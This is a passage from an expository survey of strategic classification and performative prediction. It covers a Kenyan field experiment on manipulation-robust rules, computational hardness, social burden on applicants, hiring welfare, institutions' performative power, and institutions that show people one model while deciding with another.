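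The comparison at ε = 100 is more relevant, but it favours the two-stage method because the simulated applicants followed exactly the linear formula that the method assumes, and their large movements are easy to measure. The poor result of the random-direction search shows how much the two-stage method depends on that assumption.

### The field experiment in Kenya

Real people may not follow any such formula. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), a later version of *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested a model-based rule on people who had money at stake. The study recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi and used an app to record over 1,000 indicators of their phone use.

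The researchers first measured how people behaved without incentives. They then offered randomly chosen rewards or penalties for single behaviours, such as 12 Kenyan shillings for every incoming call in a week. They used the responses to estimate what it cost people to change each behaviour. Text messages were easier to manipulate than calls, and outgoing communications were easier than incoming ones. Costs varied a lot between people, and those who considered themselves tech-savvy found manipulation easier.

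With these costs, the researchers could predict that a person with features x and cost matrix C would present the features x + C⁻¹θ to a linear rule with weights θ. This formula extends the loan example's x + εθ to many features and to costs that differ between people. Their "strategy-robust" rule minimizes squared error on the predicted features, so it is an estimate of the performative optimum. They compared it with LASSO, a standard method that fits a linear rule with few features and ignores manipulation.

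In the final phase, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people it classified as, for example, high earners or intelligent. The researchers randomly varied which rule the app used and whether participants could see its formula. On average, the strategy-robust rules were more accurate. Disclosing the formula reduced performance by 23% for the standard rules (standard error 5.9 percentage points) but only 9.3% for the strategy-robust rules (standard error 4.2 points).

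The online appendix to the 2026 version of *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* gives the behavioural model's predicted errors for rules that estimate income. It includes a cheaper version of the strategy-robust rule, which uses costs that the researchers estimated from people's answers to hypothetical questions.

| Rule | Predicted error if secret | Predicted error if public |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.572 | $3.876 |
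| Strategy-robust, costs from a survey | $3.577 | $3.644 |
| Strategy-robust, costs from the experiment | $3.584 | $3.591 |

The strategy-robust rules do slightly worse if people cannot see the formula, and better if they can. The survey version achieves about four-fifths of the predicted improvement for a public rule, which suggests that an institution might not need months of experiments. However, the three rules for guessing intelligence had nearly equal predicted errors.

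This is the best field evidence that anticipating manipulation can work, but it does not compare optimal rules with stable ones. The standard rules were naive, because the researchers fitted them to behaviour without incentives and did not retrain them until they settled. Björkegren and colleagues compared optimal and stable rules only in a simulation, with three behaviours, two cost levels and parameters chosen to make manipulation matter. Retraining never settled in the simulation. After about a thousand rounds it was alternating between rules with squared losses of about 8,400 and 1,100, while the strategy-robust rule had a loss of 6.9. The field experiment also paid people for one week's phone use instead of offering them loans, which financial regulations prevented the researchers from making.

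### When the optimum is hard to compute

Even an institution that knows every applicant's features, true class and costs may be unable to calculate the optimal classifier. Hardt and colleagues proved that finding it is NP-hard in general. An efficient method would therefore also solve many other problems, such as finding the shortest route through many cities, for which most researchers believe no efficient method exists. Hardt and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm for one common form of cost, which depends on the difference between the value assigned to an applicant's new features and the value assigned to the old ones.

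A common response to NP-hardness is to settle for a local optimum. In strategic classification, an institution could start with any classifier and keep changing its decision on one feature profile at a time for as long as accuracy improves. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that finding a classifier that no such change would improve is PLS-hard. PLS is a class of local search problems in which each step is easy but reaching a local optimum may take extremely long, and nobody knows an efficient method for the hardest of them. (Their PPAD result concerns stable models instead.)

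The proof uses the problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that the weighted links between the groups have a large total weight. Each point becomes an unqualified profile, and each link becomes a group of qualified applicants who can imitate the profile at either end. The institution cannot accept these applicants' original profiles, because a larger group of unqualified people would imitate them. It can only accept some of the unqualified profiles and let the qualified applicants imitate those.

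For a link of weight w, accepting at least one of its two profiles adds 2w in correct decisions, and each accepted profile adds w in wrong ones. The net gain is w if the institution accepts exactly one profile, and zero if it accepts both or neither. Its accuracy therefore rises with the total weight of the links between accepted and rejected profiles, so improving the classifier one profile at a time is the same as improving the division of the network one point at a time.

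These are worst-case results for an institution that can accept any set of profiles, however irregular. A bank that chooses a single threshold or a linear score searches a much smaller set of classifiers. In the loan and threshold examples, it can calculate the optimum from a short formula once it knows how applicants react.

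## Does the performative optimum serve the people being classified?

A performatively optimal classifier has the lowest loss for whoever deploys it, but it may not be the best one for the people it classifies. If a bank's loss counts only its wrong decisions, the optimum does not account for what applicants spend to pass the threshold. To change that, someone would have to add this spending to the loss.

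Applicants' costs affect the optimum indirectly, because they determine who changes their features and by how much. But the same behaviour is consistent with very different costs. Suppose acceptance became worth ten times as much to every applicant, and every change of features became ten times as costly. Everyone would make the same changes, so each classifier would induce the same data and have the same performative risk. The stable and optimal classifiers would therefore stay the same, although applicants would bear ten times the cost. The bank could not detect this difference from data on features and outcomes, however many classifiers it tried. It would need other evidence, such as people's responses to cash rewards in the Kenyan field experiment.

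### The cost of being accepted

Milli and colleagues proposed measuring the social burden of a classifier, which is the average, over all truly qualified applicants, of the lowest cost of reaching features that the classifier accepts. This cost is zero for anyone who already passes. The average includes people who do not try because the cost exceeds the value of acceptance. Milli and colleagues preferred this to measuring the average benefit that qualified applicants get after costs, because that measure assumes that people respond optimally.

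In the threshold example, raising a score costs 5 per unit, so an applicant with score x below the threshold τ needs to spend (τ − x)/0.2. Among creditworthy applicants, scores have density 2x, because people with higher scores are more often creditworthy. The burden is therefore the integral of 2x(τ − x)/0.2 from 0 to τ, or

burden(τ) = τ³/0.6.

The table compares it with the bank's error rate when everyone reacts.

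| Threshold τ | Error rate | Creditworthy applicants accepted | Social burden | Error + 0.1 × burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.290 | 91% | 0.21 | 0.311 |
| 0.60 | 0.260 | 84% | 0.36 | 0.296 |
| 0.61 | 0.258 | 83% | 0.38 | 0.296 |
| 0.70 | 0.250 | 75% | 0.57 | 0.307 |
| 0.80 | 0.260 | 64% | 0.85 | 0.345 |

Thresholds from 0.6 to 0.7 are stable, and 0.7 is optimal. Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.7 lowers the error rate from 26% to 25% but raises the burden from 0.36 to 0.57, where 1 is the value of being accepted. The error rate falls because the bank turns away applicants with original scores between 0.4 and 0.5. Out of every 1,000 applicants, it avoids 55 bad loans and refuses 45 people who would have repaid.

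Whether that is worthwhile depends on how we weigh errors against burden. If a burden of 1 counts the same as ten percentage points of error, the best threshold is about 0.61. If burden counts twice as much, the best threshold is about 0.55, which is not stable, so a bank that retrained would move away from it.

Milli and colleagues proved that this conflict is general. They assumed that features are harder to reach when they go with a higher chance of a good outcome, and that moving to features with a lower chance takes no effort. Any classifier then has the same accuracy and burden as some threshold on that chance. Raising the threshold never makes acceptance easier for anyone. Accuracy rises up to the performatively optimal threshold and falls beyond it. That optimum is never below 0.5, which is the best threshold if nobody reacts. A classifier that is more accurate than the naive one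 with a threshold of 0.5 must therefore have a higher threshold and a higher burden.

The reasonable choices in the example therefore run from 0.5 to 0.7. Above 0.7, raising the threshold makes both the bank and applicants worse off.

At thresholds of both 0.6 and 0.7, a fifth of all applicants raise their scores and spending averages 0.1 per applicant, so a measure of spending alone would not distinguish the two. But the average applicant's benefit from the system, after costs, falls from 0.5 at the lower threshold to 0.4 at the higher one because the bank accepts fewer people. Milli and colleagues showed that the conflict with accuracy remains under this measure of benefit.

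### Who bears the burden

The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose the same change is twice as burdensome for one group of applicants as for another, and creditworthy people in both groups have the same original scores. At a threshold of 0.6, the burdens are 0.36 and 0.72, a gap of 0.36. At 0.7, they are 0.57 and 1.14, a gap of 0.57. Milli and colleagues proved that such a gap never shrinks as the threshold rises.

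A gap between groups can arise even if everyone faces the same costs, when qualified people in one group tend to have features that look worse. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Errors may suggest carelessness in a native speaker, but a careful applicant who learned English later in life may make them too. Under a mild condition on costs, the gap again widens as the threshold rises.

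To see whether credit scores have this pattern, the researchers used 301,536 scores from the United States, rescaled to run from 0 to 100. On this scale, lenders typically required a score of 58 for a prime-rate loan. Borrowers counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt within the following 18 to 24 months. Among those who did not default, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers.

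The researchers then assumed that each extra point costs the same amount and calculated the gap in burden for thresholds from 0 to 100. The gap widened as the threshold rose, and it widened faster when each point cost more. It also grew quickly when they assumed that a point costs Black borrowers more. Because the difference in scores comes from real data but the costs are assumed, the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

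Making it cheaper for people to adapt may not help them. Podimata describes a result by Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan in which a subsidy for the disadvantaged group can leave everyone worse off. The threshold example shows how even a subsidy for everyone can backfire. If it halved the cost of raising a score, applicants would be willing to raise theirs by up to 0.4 instead of 0.2, and the bank's optimal threshold would rise from 0.7 to 0.9. The bank would accept the same people and make the same number of mistakes, but twice as many applicants would have to raise their scores, and their total spending would double even after the subsidy.

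### The effect of assuming perfect responses

Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that, across a broad class of models of behaviour, the optimal threshold is highest when everyone responds perfectly. Social burden rises with the threshold, so the optimal rule for perfect responses also has the highest burden of all the optimal rules in this class. A higher threshold, such as 0.8 in the example, would have a higher burden, but it is not optimal under any of these models.

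In the version of the threshold example where 10% of people do not react and the rest misjudge the threshold by about 0.1, the optimal threshold is about 0.555, with a burden of 0.28. A bank that assumed perfect responses would choose 0.7, which would double the burden and lead to more mistakes than necessary. In this case, a more realistic model of applicants would benefit both the bank and the applicants.

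### Spending that changes no scores

So far, applicants have spent more under the optimum than under most stable rules, but this isn't always the case. In the loan example without a constant, the optimal slope is lower than the stable one, and each applicant spends 0.20 instead of 0.25. If the bank adds a constant to its score, the stable and optimal models are the same, and applicants spend more than under either model without the constant.

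With s = 1.25 and ε = 0.5, that shared model has a slope of 1.25. Each applicant raises the feature by 0.625, at a cost of 0.625²/(2 × 0.5) = 0.39. The model's constant cancels the resulting increase in score, so everyone gets the score they would have had if nobody had raised the feature. The bank's loss above noise is zero, so by that measure nothing is wrong. But an applicant who stopped alone would lose 0.78 points of score and save only 0.39.

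Suppose society gave applicants' costs the same weight as the bank's loss. The total for a slope θ would be

½(1.25 − θ)² + 0.25θ²,

where the second term is each applicant's cost. This is lowest at θ = 0.833. Applicants would then spend 0.17 each, and the bank's loss above noise would be 0.09. The total is 0.26, compared with 0.39 before.

Retraining could not find this slope, even if the bank included the cost in its loss. Miller and colleagues point out that adding a penalty that depends only on the data leaves the set of stable models unchanged. In their example, a lender might want a low average rate of default as well as accurate predictions. In the loan example here, the right penalty is x², the square of the feature that an applicant presents, because its average is 1 plus the squared shift, and the squared shift equals what each applicant spends. But when the bank refits its model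 to existing data, its choice of slope cannot change x², so retraining still leads to a slope of 1.25. A bank that minimised its performative risk with the penalty included would choose 0.833. An institution therefore has to anticipate people's reactions to serve a social goal of this kind, as it does to serve its own interests.

### Accuracy and real improvement

Accuracy can matter to applicants too. Milli and colleagues count only qualified applicants in their measure of burden, partly because a loan can do lasting harm to someone who goes on to default. They also discuss organisations that use machine learning to decide who gets help after a disaster. People who game the system take resources from those in need, which is a reason for a stricter rule. But people in need may find it very hard to change their features, so Milli and colleagues recommend a threshold between the naive and optimal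 ones.

The effort a classifier prompts may also be worthwhile in itself. Suppose that, in the loan example with a constant, each unit increase in the feature improves the outcome by 1.25. Each applicant still raises the feature by 0.625 at a cost of 0.39, but the average outcome now rises by 0.78. The optimal slope is still 1.25, and the bank's loss above noise is still zero. If a unit of outcome is worth as much as a unit of cost, society gains 0.39 per applicant, whereas it loses 0.39 if raising the feature doesn't change the outcome. The bank could see from its data that outcomes had improved, but its loss would be the same in both cases.

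An institution that wants to encourage improvement therefore has to know which features affect the outcome. For instance, paying off debt and opening more credit cards may both predict repayment in old records, but only paying off debt makes a borrower more creditworthy. Podimata writes that John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt showed in 2020 that designing rules that reward improvement but not gaming amounts to working out what causes what.

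People's reactions can help an institution learn which features affect outcomes, because they act like an experiment. Podimata describes work by Yahav Bechavod, Katrina Ligett and colleagues in which an institution retrains a linear model in batches. As people change the features that raise their scores, the institution can observe which changes affect outcomes, and over time it recovers the true effects. Yonadav Shavit, Benjamin Edelman and Brian Axelrod gave separate algorithms for improving people's outcomes, predicting outcomes after people react, and estimating causal effects. The performative optimum corresponds to the second goal, which may require a different rule from the other two.

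### Hiring and the welfare of workers

People who really improve can still end up worse off. In Somerstep and colleagues' hiring model, workers decide whether to train. Under the conditions of their theorems, a performatively optimal policy produces more skilled workers than any stable policy and is at least as good for the employer.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that hiring an unskilled worker does the employer no harm. For any given workforce, the employer does best to hire everyone, so under a stable policy nobody has a reason to train. An employer who anticipates reactions will turn some people away, which gives workers a reason to train and makes the employer better off. But workers can only lose from this change if the wage stays the same, because under the stable policy they already got the full wage without paying for training.

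The same pattern appeared in the researchers' simulations of a more complex market, where skill varied continuously. The optimal policy generally led to more skilled workers, but their total welfare was lower than under a stable policy.

The effect of optimal policies on equality between groups was less consistent. In the simple model, when a test separates skilled from unskilled workers very well, optimal policies leave little or no difference in skill between two groups with the same costs and opportunities. Stable policies can leave a large difference, because the employer may expect less of one group, whose members may then have less reason to train. In simulations where the two groups competed in the same market and had different training costs, optimal policies were no better than stable ones at preventing such differences.

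### Power to steer people

The employer in this model gains by changing the workforce rather than by judging it more accurately. This is steering, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect with the power that large digital platforms have over their users. In the threshold example, moving from 0.6 to 0.7 would raise the error rate on the existing data, so the whole benefit of the move comes from steering.

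In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) proposed a way to measure an institution's ability to do this. An institution's performative power P is the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by switching to any available model. If the loss changes by at most L_z when a data point moves by one unit, then a model fitted to existing data has a performative risk at most 4L_zP above the optimum. An institution can therefore gain a lot from anticipating reactions only if it can change people's data a lot or its loss is very sensitive to small changes in the data.

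One example of the danger is a video platform that wants to predict which videos will bring in revenue. It could improve its predictions by learning what viewers like. It could also reward creators for making videos that resemble their previous ones, so that their audiences become easier to predict, or recommend addictive videos to keep people watching. Any of these could lower the platform's loss.

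In strategic classification, an institution's power over applicants depends on how much they need what it offers. Suppose applicants in the threshold example can get a loan elsewhere on terms half as good. Acceptance by the bank is then worth only 0.5 more than the alternative, so applicants will raise their scores by at most 0.1. The bank's optimal threshold falls from 0.7 to 0.6. Its error rate is still 25%, but the burden falls from 0.57 to 0.36.

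The institution has the most power when it can set a different rule for each person. A single threshold makes only a fifth of applicants raise their scores. If the bank could set a personal threshold 0.2 above each applicant's original score, everyone would raise their score, and each would spend as much as acceptance was worth.

Competition has the opposite effect. In the model of *Performative Power*, two firms offer the same service, and applicants choose whichever firm is easier to satisfy. Each firm undercuts the other until neither can lower its threshold without making a loss, and then neither has any performative power. This helps applicants get accepted, but it can reduce accuracy. In the threshold example, if a good loan earns as much as a bad one loses, two competing banks would accept everyone, including the half of applicants who are not creditworthy.

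Another model in the same paper has many firms that share a loss function and divide the population evenly. As the number of firms grows, a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point. If the firms colluded, they would choose the performative optimum. Frankel and Kartik expected something similar of banks that use the same credit data. A monopolist in such a market would also choose the optimum, which is another reason not to assume it is best for society.

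### Showing people one model and using another

The performative optimum does limit the institution in one way, because people react to the model it actually uses. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens without that limit. The institution publishes a model φ but secretly makes decisions with another model θ, so its loss is the decoupled risk DPR(φ, θ). It can then choose the lowest entry in the whole table of decoupled risks, instead of the lowest on the diagonal.

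Whenever the performative optimum is not stable, an institution can achieve a lower loss by publishing one model and privately using another. It could publish the optimal model and make its decisions with whichever model best fits the resulting data. It can often do better still by publishing something else. In the coin example with μ = ε = 0.2, a forecaster who publishes forecasts of 0% and 100% shifts the true chances to 20% and 80%. Privately using 20% and 80% gives a loss of 0.160, compared with 0.183 at the optimum.

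Deception can lower the cost to applicants of changing their features. In the loan example without a constant, the bank could announce that the feature does not matter, so nobody would change it, and then score people with the full slope of 1.25. The bank's loss above noise would be zero, and applicants would bear no cost. By this measure alone, they would be better off than at the optimum, even though the bank had misled them.

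Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues also consider an institution that limits its own deception because it fears losing users. They represent this fear as a penalty on the squared difference between the model it shows people and the model it uses. If the performative optimum is not stable, some deception still benefits the institution, because the penalty is smaller than the gain when the difference is small enough. They argue that self-restraint is therefore not enough to protect people, who often cannot do without a lender or a public service, and they call for regulation. In their simulation of a company selling 100 products, showing customers one set of prices and charging another earned more revenue than the performative optimum. The simulated customers believed whatever prices they saw, but real customers would probably learn to distrust a company that kept charging them different prices.
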